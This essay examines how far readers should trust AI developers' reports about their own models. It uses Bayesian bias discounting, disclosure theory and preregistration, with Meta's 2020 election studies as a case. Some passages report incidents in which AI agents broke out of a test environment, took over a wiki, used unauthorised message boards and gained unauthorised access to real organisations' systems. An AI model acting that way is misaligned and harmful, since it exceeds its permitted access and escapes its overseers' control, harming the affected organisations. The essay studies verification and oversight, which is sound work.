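Developers and outside testers both influence which claims about closed models get tested, so the claims in this record are not a random sample. Developers decide which models to release, when to retire them and who gets access. OpenAI told METR's investigators that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, but the dates it set for their investigation excluded that period. If developers mostly give access to the work they are most confident in, the tested claims will look better than the rest. Outsiders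 prefer to test claims that seem surprising or exaggerated, which would make the tested claims look worse, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

Of the 69 papers in Angermeir and colleagues' study that used OpenAI's models, two were partly reproducible, three were not, and nobody could test the other 64. The share that was at least partly reproducible could therefore be anywhere from 3%, if all 64 would have failed, to 96%, if all would have succeeded. Any narrower range depends on an assumption about the untested papers.

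Claims about how unreleased models behave are the hardest for outsiders to test, and they may be the ones regulators most want to check. A smaller open-weight model may lack the ability being studied, so it can't always serve as a substitute, and outsiders depend on the developer to give them access to the original.

A random draw would remove much of this bias without giving outsiders general access. Suppose a developer publishes 50 figures about an unreleased model, and an outside body picks five at random and watches the developer rerun those tests. If ten of the 50 figures had errors that a rerun would reveal, the draw would include at least one of them about 69% of the time. The developer could not predict which figures would be picked, so it would have a reason to be careful with all 50. A rerun with the same software would repeat any systematic error, so the outside body would also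 need to run some tests of its own.

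## How much to discount a finding that only its authors can check

Unless outsiders rerun a developer's tests, readers have to judge how far to believe its findings. They can use Bayes' rule, a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The formula shows that more data can make up for a weak test, but not for a source that might have reported success whatever the tests showed.

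### From a prior to a belief

Suppose a developer reports that a certain pattern of activity inside its model comes before each citation the model invents. A reader first needs a prior, the probability that the claim is true, judged before seeing the report. If about one in five claims of this sort is true, the prior is 20%. The arithmetic is easier with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Here the odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

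The reader also needs to know how good the test is. Suppose it detects a true effect 80% of the time and shows an effect in 5% of the cases where there is none (its false-positive rate). A reported effect is then 0.8/0.05 = 16 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. This number is the likelihood ratio. A reader who starts with a 20% belief in the claim has prior odds of 0.25, and multiplying these by 16 gives new odds of 4, or a belief of 80%.

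Counting gives the same result. Of 1,000 such claims, 200 are true and 800 are false. The test supports 160 of the true claims and 40 of the false ones, so 160 of the 200 supported claims are true.

This assumes that the developer reports whatever the test shows. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) adds a term for bias, u, the share of results that would not have supported the claim but are reported as if they did. Bias here covers anything in the design, data, analysis or presentation that produces a finding where there should be none, including honest mistakes as well as manipulation. It excludes chance, which the 5% already covers.

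If u is 0.1, the developer also reports success for a tenth of the results that did not support the claim. That adds 4 of the 40 true claims that the test missed and 76 of the 760 false claims that it correctly rejected. The developer now reports success for 164 true claims and 116 false ones, and belief rises only to 59%. As a formula:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − u) × 0.8 + u] / [(1 − u) × 0.05 + u]

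| Source bias (u) | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the report | Highest belief any test could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 80% | Close to 100% |
| 0.01 | 13.5 | 77% | 96% |
| 0.05 | 8.3 | 68% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 59% | 71% |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 39% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 30% | 33% |

Every row starts from a prior of 20%. A little bias does a lot of damage because most of the claims under test are false, so even a small share of misreported failures adds many false successes. (Anyone who compares this formula with the 2005 paper should know that a table there lacked a pair of brackets, which Ioannidis (2022), in *Correction*, restored.)

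### Why more data cannot overcome doubt about the source

The last column of the table follows from the formula. The top of the fraction is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. The bottom can't fall below u, because the source would still misreport some failures even if the test were perfect. The likelihood ratio therefore can't exceed 1/u.

Suppose the developer collects far more data, until its test detects 99% of true effects and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The test alone would have a likelihood ratio of 990 instead of 16. But if u is 0.1, the ratio for the report rises only from 5.7 to 9.8, and belief in the claim reaches only 71%. Ioannidis (2007) gave the general limit in a reply to critics. Belief can't exceed 1 − u/(R + u), where R is the prior odds, so a report can raise belief above 50% only if u is smaller than R. With a prior of 20%, R is 0.25, so u has to be below 0.25.

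Several papers from one access programme can share a source of bias that limits how much evidence they provide together. The teams may all use recording software with the same fault, or the developer may approve only papers it likes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the programme produces support for a claim whether or not the claim is true, and a 90% chance that every paper reports an honest, independent test. The table compares this case with one in which the papers' biases are unrelated and each paper has a u of 0.1.

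| Papers, all supporting the claim | Belief if their biases are unrelated | Belief if they share one bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 59% |
| 2 | 89% | 62% |
| 3 | 98% | 58% |
| 5 | Over 99% | 50% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 33% |

If the papers supporting a finding may share a bias, a second paper raises belief in the finding slightly, but further papers lower it. An unbiased test misses a true effect one time in five, so five such tests would all detect it only about a third of the time. A biased programme would report success all five times, so a longer run of successes without a failure more strongly suggests bias.

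A second source with its own faults is worth much more, as the middle column shows. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, showed that replication raises the probability that a finding is true. They also cite a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently.

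### Partly reliable witnesses

Philosophers have studied a more general version of this problem, in which a person hears several reports from a source that may be unreliable. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) assumes that a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one answers at random.

Suppose a reader thinks a source is 90% likely to be reliable, and that if it is unreliable it supports any claim half the time. One supporting report has a likelihood ratio of (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5)/(0.1 × 0.5) = 19. Ten supporting reports on the same claim have a ratio of about 9,200, because an unreliable source would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of supporting the claim all ten times. In this case, repetition overcomes doubt about the source.

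But if the unreliable source always supports the claim, the ratio is 1/0.1 = 10, the same ceiling as before, whether there is one report or ten. Claveau (2013) argues in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that unreliable sources in science are usually biased in one direction and seldom random. If a sponsor's interests or a faulty instrument produced the first result, the same cause will produce the second. Claveau's example is OPERA's report of faster-than-light neutrinos. Physicists would have been indifferent to a repeat with exactly the same equipment.

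Claveau's description fits a developer better than the coin does, because a developer's commercial interests push mostly one way and a faulty grading program makes the same mistakes on every run. But the description is too simple, because Claveau's biased source never reports a failure. In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes describe a version in which good sources make chance errors and biased ones sometimes report against their bias. Their article *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* points out that a long run of agreement never looks too good to be true in Bovens and Hartmann's model, because that model leaves out systematic bias and the chance errors of good instruments.

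Published failures can therefore make a developer's successes more believable. If biased programmes never reported failures, four supporting papers and one failure would be far better evidence than five supporting papers. Readers should give the failure less weight than that, because a biased developer could occasionally publish a harmless one. But if a developer's tests should miss something one time in five and the developer has never reported a miss, readers have reason to raise u.

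### Tries that nobody reports

Selective reporting needs a separate calculation because it can mislead readers even if every test is honest. Suppose a developer tests a false claim ten times, each time with independent data and a 5% false-positive rate. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the claim is true, at least one positive result is almost certain. If the developer reports only its best result, a positive finding has a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 and raises a reader's belief in the claim from 20% to 38%, about the same as with a u of 0.3.

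The same ten tries are very informative if the developer reports them all. Exactly one success in ten happens about 32% of the time when the claim is false but only about four times in a million when it is true, so with one success the claim is almost certainly false. With eight successes, it would almost certainly be true.

A dispute about research fields with many competing teams suggests that the number of tries does no harm if people can see it. Ioannidis argued in 2005 that findings become less credible as more teams join a field. Two statisticians, Goodman and Greenland (2007), replied that more studies produce more false positives in total but not a higher proportion of them. Ioannidis answered that the trouble comes when teams highlight only their positive results, and that many teams make genuine progress when all the results are available.

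### What should raise or lower u

Readers should use different values of u for different kinds of results from a developer. Ioannidis expects more bias where researchers have more freedom in their designs, definitions and measures. In a drug trial, for instance, a scale for schizophrenia symptoms leaves more room for choice than a count of deaths. In 2005 he gave artificial intelligence as an example of a field still experimenting with its methods and reporting only the best results. A developer has much more of this freedom when it measures how often its model deceives people than when it reports a computer-checked proof.

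Money also raises u, and drug trials give a rough idea of how much. Suppose independent trials favour 50 products in 100. With the sponsorship ratio of 1.27 described earlier, company trials would favour 63.5. If the companies' products are no better and the independent trials are unbiased, then 13.5 of the 50 results that should have been unfavourable came out favourable, so u is 0.27. If companies mostly pay for trials of their more promising products, u is lower. The estimate also depends heavily on the starting figure. If independent trials favoured 70 products in 100, the same ratio would imply a u of 0.63. These values can't simply be carried over from medicine to AI, but they make 0.1 look moderate rather than harsh.

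The source's own track record would be a better guide. With the prior and test used here, the share of reported successes that are true is (0.2 + 0.05u)/(0.25 + u). If outsiders rechecked a random sample of a developer's findings, u would be about 0.04 if 70% held up and about 0.17 if only half did. The sample has to be random, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers still control access to their models.

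### Reading a refusal

Sometimes the only thing a reader knows about a check is that the developer refused it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains why a refusal can be bad news. In his example, a seller has a box of zero to 100 apples and may say nothing about the number but may not lie. A seller with three apples would say "at least three" to get a better price, so buyers conclude that a seller who says nothing has none. If the seller promises at least six, buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. Every seller therefore does best by telling the whole truth. Similarly, in Milgrom's (1981) *Good News and Bad News*, buyers expect any information that a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

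The argument depends on strict conditions: buyers must know that the seller knows the number, disclosure must be free and easy to verify, and buyers must think the matter through. Even when disclosure costs little, the highest-quality sellers don't always disclose. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) cites studies in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings. A developer with an excellent reputation might likewise see no need to prove itself.

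Disclosure is often risky for AI developers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that publishing details of safeguards, or of how a developer tests them, could expose weaknesses to attackers. It adds that developers may also withhold test results because they show that the safeguards are inadequate. Outsiders cannot tell which of these reasons explains why a developer has withheld something.

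A reader can account for a refusal to disclose data by adjusting u, the chance that a developer would report success whatever it found. Among the 200 imaginary companies in the section on company data, those with unsound data were 4.5 times as likely to refuse as the others when nothing prevented disclosure. Suppose the reader starts with a u of 0.1. If the developer refuses without a good reason, multiplying the odds by 4.5 raises them from 1/9 to 1/2. This raises u to about 0.33 and lowers belief in the developer's claim from 59% to 37%. If a law forbids disclosure, u stays at 0.1 and belief at 59%.

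### Findings that hurt their author

If a developer reports that its model misbehaved, u should usually be close to zero, because the developer would gain nothing by reporting a failed search for misbehaviour as a success. The likelihood ratio therefore stays just under 16, and belief in the finding rises to nearly 80%.

This holds even if the developer hides many other embarrassing results, a practice Ioannidis calls reverse bias. Hiding results makes such reports rarer in the same proportion whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio doesn't change. But it does make reassuring reports weaker evidence. Suppose the prior probability that a model has some dangerous behaviour is 20%, and the developer runs the same test and reports finding nothing. The probability falls to 5% if the developer reports every result, but only to 10% if it hides 30% of its positive results.

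Developers' 2026 reports about their own models' misbehaviour are a good test of this reasoning. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic added a fourth in September. *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) called the September report one of the more uncomfortable self-assessments a major AI laboratory had released that year.

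But a model that can break into real systems is also a powerful product. In April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", though he granted that some safety concerns were legitimate. Altman runs a competitor, but others had similar suspicions. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* sympathized with the cynics and noted that Anthropic released Fable, a version of Mythos with safeguards, two months later. Hussain (2026), in *Who’s afraid of ‘rogue AI’?*, reported an investigation's claim that OpenAI and Anthropic had exaggerated such scares while arguing for rules that only giant companies could afford.

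Publishing a warning can bring a laboratory publicity, but rivals also read it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can publish verified evidence of a danger. Publication leads defenders to reduce the danger, but a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. In the model, the most advanced laboratories lose most from this reaction, so they withhold such evidence more often. Suppose half of all dangerous findings come from advanced laboratories, which publish 20% of theirs, while the others publish 40%. Then only a third of the warnings come from advanced laboratories. A warning would therefore be weaker evidence of a laboratory's lead than it seems, and some of the most serious dangers would go unreported.

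Ding also finds that if a laboratory's only gain from a warning is a lower risk of a shared accident, voluntary warnings reduce that risk even though they spur the rival on. Outside rewards, which would include good publicity, can remove this guarantee. But Ding's model assumes that the evidence is verified, so readers can't use it to estimate how many unverified warnings are false.

It therefore makes sense to judge each claim in a report separately. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's own search of 141,000 transcripts had missed the fourth break-in. Readers can take that admission almost at face value, because it makes the company look careless and does nothing to promote its models. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases. That result reflects well on the company, so it deserves the ordinary discount. The claim that the break-ins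 happened falls in between, since they were embarrassing but also showed what the models could do. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic likewise admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and this admission deserves more trust than the report's description of the model as significantly more capable than any before it.

A developer may also disclose bad news because silence would look worse. *False Modesty* explains that the disclosure argument implies a seller should reveal even mediocre or bad news, or buyers will suspect something worse. After OpenAI's announcement in July, people might well have wondered about a competitor that said nothing. This motive gives a company no reason to invent an incident, but it may lead the company to reveal only as much as it has to. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, writes that OpenAI seems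 to have known that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki many months before the incident became public. Readers can therefore believe that a reported incident happened without assuming that it was the only one or the worst.

Outside evidence supports the general claim that these models misbehave. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a British safety evaluation found agents running on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to employees, who may share confidential information, and to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred. The investigation could test Anthropic's reassuring claims, which need outside checking more than its embarrassing ones.

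### Objections to the discount

An obvious complaint is that u is guesswork. Goodman and Greenland went further, objecting that even a supposedly minimal bias of 10% drastically weakens every study, so Ioannidis's model rules out convincing evidence by assumption and can't prove that most findings are false. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* notes that other critics have found the model's assumptions too pessimistic.

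The formula calculates how much a given amount of bias, u, should lower belief in a finding, but the amount itself has to be guessed. Leaving u out amounts to guessing that it is zero. Readers don't need an exact value, though. With the prior and test used here, belief passes 50% only if u is below about 0.17, so someone who wants to know whether a claim is more likely true than false only has to judge whether the source's u is above or below that figure. If that is unclear, the report doesn't settle the question.

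Goodman and Greenland also objected that the calculation uses only whether a result was significant, not how strong it was. Stronger results raise the ratio, but only up to 1/u while readers have to take them on trust. A developer can lower u by letting others examine its transcripts and grading program for mistakes.

Another objection is that a discount punishes developers for candour, since those that publish no tests have no findings to criticise or discount. Silence is a problem, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites the example of Microsoft, which never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had sometimes turned deceptive and aggressive towards users in 2023. Other companies may do the same if they gain nothing from openness.

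A blanket discount would deserve this objection. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) comes close to defending one, arguing that even a sophisticated and transparent self-evaluation has a limitation nothing can remove, because the evaluator and the evaluated are the same. That limitation is a reason to keep u above zero for every favourable claim, but it doesn't justify treating all developers alike. A discount that varies with the evidence rewards candour, since admissions of failure get almost full credit and a developer that shares its records gets a lower u. The discount also can't make a favourable report count against a claim, because even if u were 1, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and belief would stay at the prior.

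A developer can earn some of this credit without publishing everything. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers how much outside reviewers working within a company should disclose. If they disclose nothing, the public can't judge the scope or quality of the review. Announcing only that a review took place might give false reassurance. Under a better arrangement, the developer could correct factual errors and request redactions within a fixed time, while the reviewers kept editorial control. Such a report would give readers good reason to lower u, while a bare announcement would give them very little reason to do so.

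The last objection is that a safety warning may justify action even if it is probably wrong. This is true, but it is consistent with the discount, because how much to believe a warning and what to do about it are separate questions. Suppose a precaution would prevent a disaster and costs one twenty-fifth as much as the disaster would. It is worth taking if the probability of the disaster is above 4%. If the probability is 2% before the warning, a warning from a source with a u of 0.3, which has a likelihood ratio of only 2.6, raises it to 5% and justifies the precaution. With a u of 0.6, the probability would reach only about 3%, so the reliability of the source can still determine whether the precaution is justified.

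How confident we need to be in a finding before acting on it also depends on who bears the burden of the precaution and who gains from it. When Anthropic warned about Mythos Preview, it gave defenders a chance to fix flaws in widely used software. They could check each flaw as they fixed it, and the repairs were useful whatever Anthropic's motives were. A licensing rule that shut smaller competitors out of the market would impose a much larger burden and be harder to reverse, and it could enrich the companies whose warnings had prompted it. A government should want an outside check before adopting such a rule based on those warnings.

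## What preregistration can and cannot make up for

A developer that runs ten tests and reports only the best result can mislead readers even if it ran every test honestly. It could rule this out by announcing beforehand which test it will run and promising to publish the result. Researchers in medicine and psychology already do this, and a developer could do the same without giving anyone access to its model.

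### How a plan works

Researchers preregister a study by depositing a dated plan before they collect the data, or at least before they look at them. The plan includes their question, the number of observations, the main measure and the analysis. Medical registries keep the original entry and any later changes, so readers can compare what the researchers planned with what they published.

Suppose a developer wants to show that a new training method reduces fake citations. It could measure the share of citations that are fake, the share of answers with at least one fake, or the share of fakes in answers about medicine. If the method does nothing, and each measure independently has a 5% chance of showing an improvement, the chance that at least one does is about 14%. If the developer names one main measure in advance, the chance of a false improvement on the main test is only 5%. The developer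 can still report the other two measures if it says they were not the main test.

A registered report goes further than preregistration because a journal's referees review the plan before anyone knows the results, and the journal agrees to publish whatever the researchers find if they follow the plan. The researchers then have less reason to bury a failure.

| What may go wrong | Preregistration | Registered report |
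|---|---|---|
| Researchers pick the best of several measures | Readers can catch it by comparing plan and paper | The same, and the referees already know the plan |
| Researchers never publish a failed study | Leaves a trace in a public registry | Mostly prevents it |
| The test has a systematic error | Misses it | Referees may spot it in the plan |
| Researchers invent data | Misses it | Misses it |
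| Researchers saw the answer before writing the plan | Misses it | Misses it, unless the referees change the test |

### Results before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, none was registered in advance and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. The 25 published later were all in a public registry before their results came out, and only two (8%) found a benefit.

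The later trials also show how researchers might once have found more successes. In 12 of the 25, the treatment significantly improved a cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If researchers had been free to make that measure their main result, between 48% and 56% of the later trials would have counted as successes, close to the old rate of 57%. The exact figure depends on how many of the two real successes were among the 12.

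Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the drop. Fewer placebo comparisons don't explain it, because the later trials were no less likely to compare a treatment with a placebo. Unpublished failures probably don't explain the older figure, because nearly all of the institute's large trials are published. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin therefore don't claim that registration caused the drop.

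The dates in their tables are another reason for caution. Twelve of the 25 later trials were first funded before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the registry, so the researchers probably registered these trials after starting them. Registration could still have stopped them from choosing an outcome after seeing the results, but strict preregistration would have come before the trials began.

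Registered reports show a similar contrast. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported it in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. If ordinary studies also supported their first hypothesis 44% of the time, and researchers never distorted a result, they would have to publish every success and only about one failure in 30 to reach 96%. Researchers may also choose the registered format for claims they already doubt, which could explain some of the gap. Scheel and colleagues consider less biased reporting a plausible factor.

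A plan without a journal's promise to publish seems to do less. In 193 preregistered psychology studies, an average of 69% of results were positive, compared with 68% in 193 similar studies without a plan. The preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116. Researchers who preregister may differ from their colleagues in other ways, so plans may still reduce selective reporting, but these figures make it unsafe to assume that a plan eliminates it.

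### Plans that nobody compares with the paper

A plan may fail because nobody checks whether the researchers followed it. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. They found undeclared differences from the plan in 58 of them (87%). The trial researchers had correctly reported 76% of their planned main outcomes and 55% of their planned secondary ones, and had added 365 outcomes without telling readers that these were new.

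An undeclared change doesn't prove that anyone was hiding a bad result, and Goldacre and colleagues did not judge motives. But they cite earlier research in which the changes favoured significant results in about half the trials examined.

Researchers sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, although both were listed as endorsing the reporting guidelines that the trials had broken. Checking a trial took between one and seven hours, so a journal would have time to do it before publication.

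Still, the registries let outsiders find these changes without the researchers' permission. Outsiders could do the same for research on a closed model if its developer published a plan, because they would need only the plan and the report.

Even specialists in research reform have said they had preregistered analyses when they had not. In 2023, Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that new findings in the social and behavioural sciences replicated at a high rate when laboratories used rigorous methods, including preregistration. The team included the executive director of the Center for Open Science, which promotes preregistration. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Bak-Coleman and Devezer pointed out that the project had set out to study something else, and that the team had not preregistered its analyses of replicability, although it claimed it had.

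The journal retracted the paper in 2024 after investigating for more than seven months. The problems it listed included "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data" (quoted in Jessica, 2024, *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*). Jessica, a computer scientist who reviewed the dispute for the journal, also searched for the plans that, according to the retracted paper, existed for the project's pilot studies, but found only a handful.

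The pilots mattered because the laboratories had used them to try out hypotheses before the main experiments. Readers needed to know what happened in them to judge the high success rate, and two reviewers had complained before publication that these details were missing. The critics could make their case because the project's files were public. If a developer ran pilots on a closed model, outsiders would have no such files to search.

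### A careful plan for a bad test

Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is preregistration worthwhile?* that preregistration addresses the wrong problem. In their view, researchers can learn from a statistical test only as much as the link between its statistical model and their theory allows. Preregistration doesn't strengthen a weak link, and Szollosi and colleagues see little reason to expect it to lead researchers to better theories.

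The blog post *the value or lack of value of preregistration* (2020) quotes a critic, Francis, who asks whether a successful prediction would mean anything if the researcher had made it by tossing a coin. The post also describes a preregistered study that seemed to show that seeing inequality makes people less willing to support redistribution in public. The researchers had predicted the opposite, but their theory was loose enough to fit either result, and the one they got was consistent with chance.

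In *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile*, Nosek and colleagues (2019) argued that preregistration makes findings more credible because a plan helps readers tell planned analyses from unplanned ones. They also acknowledged that writing a good plan takes practice and researchers need humility when they report what they did.

The two sides are closer than they first appeared. The original title of the critics' paper called preregistration "redundant, at best". Donkin and Szollosi, in *Unpacking the Disagreement*, explained that they had meant only that having a plan is not a sign of good science. In a response, Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet likewise took the paper as a reminder that applied behavioural work is only as good as the theories behind it. Lakens (2025), however, endorsed another researcher's view that most criticism of preregistration is "half-baked"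 and already answered.

The objection has some force for tests of AI models, where researchers often disagree about what they are measuring. Suppose a developer registers a test for deception that counts only false statements. A model that misleads people only by leaving things out would pass. The developer could follow its plan exactly, publish every result, and still give readers a wrong idea of how deceptive the model is.

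But if the developer publishes the plan before the test, outsiders can criticise that definition before anyone knows which result it favours. Referees for a registered report could insist on a better one. A plan can't repair a bad test by itself.

### The Facebook and Instagram election study

The closest real test of preregistration under a company's control came during the 2020 American election, when Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with 17 outside academics on a series of studies of how the platforms affected voters.

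The terms gave the academics considerable protection. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and could not censor findings. Meta covered the research costs, but the academics took no pay from it. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) report in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* that the lead academics had the final say over the preregistered plan, the analysis and the text.

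The academics had less control over the data. Meta and NORC, a survey organisation, collected it. Meta's staff wrote the code that made the raw platform data usable, and the academics reviewed and approved that code. The academics could check code and watch on a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran it, but they did not have the raw data on individual users.

Most of the experiments found little or no effect on political attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that cutting posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users had no measurable effect on eight preregistered measures of attitudes. Allcott and colleagues removed political advertisements from some users' feeds for six weeks and found no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation or turnout. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues also found no effect on attitudes in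 *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, published in July 2026.

These findings suited Meta, so without the plans, readers might have suspected that the team had tried dozens of measures and published only the ones that showed no harm. That suspicion is much harder to sustain because the academics had named the main measures in advance and Meta could not block publication.

The project also had an observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who attended 350 online meetings, spent more than 500 hours watching the team, and conducted 41 interviews. Interviewed by Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Wagner considered the studies trustworthy and called them "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path breaking". But he described the academics as having "independence by permission" and did not think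 others should copy the arrangement. Meta, however, credited the academics with "full operational and intellectual independence throughout" in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023).

Most of Wagner's examples are decisions made before the plans or outside them. Meta would not let the academics test new features that might reduce polarisation, so they could test only changes such as removing reshared posts or switching off an account. Meta also guided the order of the papers, with its researchers suggesting that the experiments come first. They privately expected the experiments to show the smallest effects. They had an innocent reason for the suggestion, because the experiments were also the quickest to analyse, but the first headlines were favourable to Meta.

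Academics can't include data in a plan if they don't know the data exist. Another team asked for data on who was connected to whom and didn't get them. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that a different kind of network data would have been possible. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees had told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

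### Emergency changes to the news feed

A more serious problem came to light a year after the first papers. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Guess and colleagues had compared Facebook's usual algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first. According to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, people with the chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook but were not significantly less polarised. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one.

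Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had changed the algorithm during the experiment. Meta had introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" measures to limit false claims of voter fraud, and Guess and colleagues had not reported them. Using a different set of Meta's data, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% in a period that began on 3 November.

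The two figures can be combined only roughly, because the teams defined untrustworthy content differently and a surge of misinformation around the election complicates the estimate. Of the experiment's 91 days, 51 fell on or after 3 November. If the emergency measures cut the algorithmic feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24% on those days and did not affect the chronological feed, the gap without them would have been about 32% instead of 41%. The algorithmic feed would still have had a smaller share of untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but the difference would have been smaller than readers of the paper would have thought.

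Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in the original paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Two members of the project, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), later strongly rejected a broader accusation that research of this kind gave companies control over how variables were coded. In the same paper, *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, they agreed that companies have too much power over access to data.

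Their critics responded in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that none of the original papers had explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. They also objected that the academics relied on the platforms' own classifiers. In the study of like-minded sources, for example, the team used Facebook's internal software to estimate each user's political leaning. The academics may well be right that they made the coding decisions, but that doesn't answer the complaint about the feed.

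Nobody could have learned about the emergency measures from the plan. The experiment estimated how outcomes with the chronological feed differed from outcomes with the algorithmic one. The academics had committed to a way of measuring and comparing these outcomes, but Meta had not committed to keeping the algorithm the same. Meta could therefore change it while the academics followed their plan exactly.

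Randomly assigning users to the two feeds didn't solve this either. It protects against events that affect both groups alike, but the emergency measures changed the feed that only one group used. A week-by-week analysis might have shown the gap widening in November, but the academics would have needed a dated record of the changes to work out how much of that was due to Meta and how much to the election. Bagchi and colleagues note that the public still doesn't know the timing or exact effects of most of these changes.

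Meta introduced the measures to limit misinformation, and there is no evidence that it meant to influence the study. But it could have made the same changes to influence the results. An AI developer has similar power over an outside study of its chatbot. If it tightens a filter in the third week of a six-week study, the researchers may credit the model with an improvement that came from the filter.

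### Running the experiment before registering it

The academics in the Meta study at least had to wait for an election, but a developer studying its own model can run the experiment privately, see the answer, and then register the plan. The heart trials that Kaplan and Irvin examined each had direct costs of more than $500,000 a year, and nobody could have rehearsed one in secret. Running a model through 1,000 test scenarios of 5,000 tokens each would cost $50 at a price of $10 per million tokens.

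Researchers need trial runs to find out whether their prompts and software work, so trial runs are not dishonest in themselves. A pilot in psychology does little harm if the researchers report it and recruit new people for the main study. If the pilot succeeded by luck, the main study will probably fail.

Preregistration may add nothing if the developer has already run the same test privately, because a model can give much the same answers every time. Suppose a developer privately tries ten sets of prompts to look for an effect that doesn't exist. As in the earlier example of ten unreported tests, there is about a 40% chance that at least one set will seem to show the effect. The developer then registers that set and runs it again on the same version of the model. With random sampling turned off, the result will probably be the same, because it came from a chance choice of prompts and the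 prompts haven't changed. A reader who first thought the claim was 20% likely to be true should now think it about 38% likely, the same as if there had been no plan.

Drawing new prompts at random after the developer has registered its plan would solve this part of the problem. A false claim would again pass only one time in twenty, however many private runs came first. But the developer may also have tried ten grading programs and kept the one that made its model look best. New prompts would not correct that choice, and the plan would commit the developer to using the faulty grader.

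### Records, fixed versions and sealed plans

Readers could rule out unreported trial runs before registration only if someone other than the developer kept the access records. If the model ran in a secure enclave, for instance, the enclave's operator could log every test and let an auditor check which ones came before the plan was registered. If the auditor found 40 similar earlier tests, readers would know that the registered result might be the best of 41. But the developer could also run another copy of the model on its own computers, so the log would have to cover every copy, or readers would have to trust the developer's statement that there were no other runs.

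The records for studies of a product in use should also cover changes to the product. Bagchi and colleagues ask platforms to consistently disclose major changes to their algorithms. A dated list of the 63 emergency measures would have let Guess and colleagues analyse the periods before and after them separately.

The developer should also commit to one version of the model. The plan should include a fingerprint of the weights file, along with the hidden instructions, filters and sampling settings.

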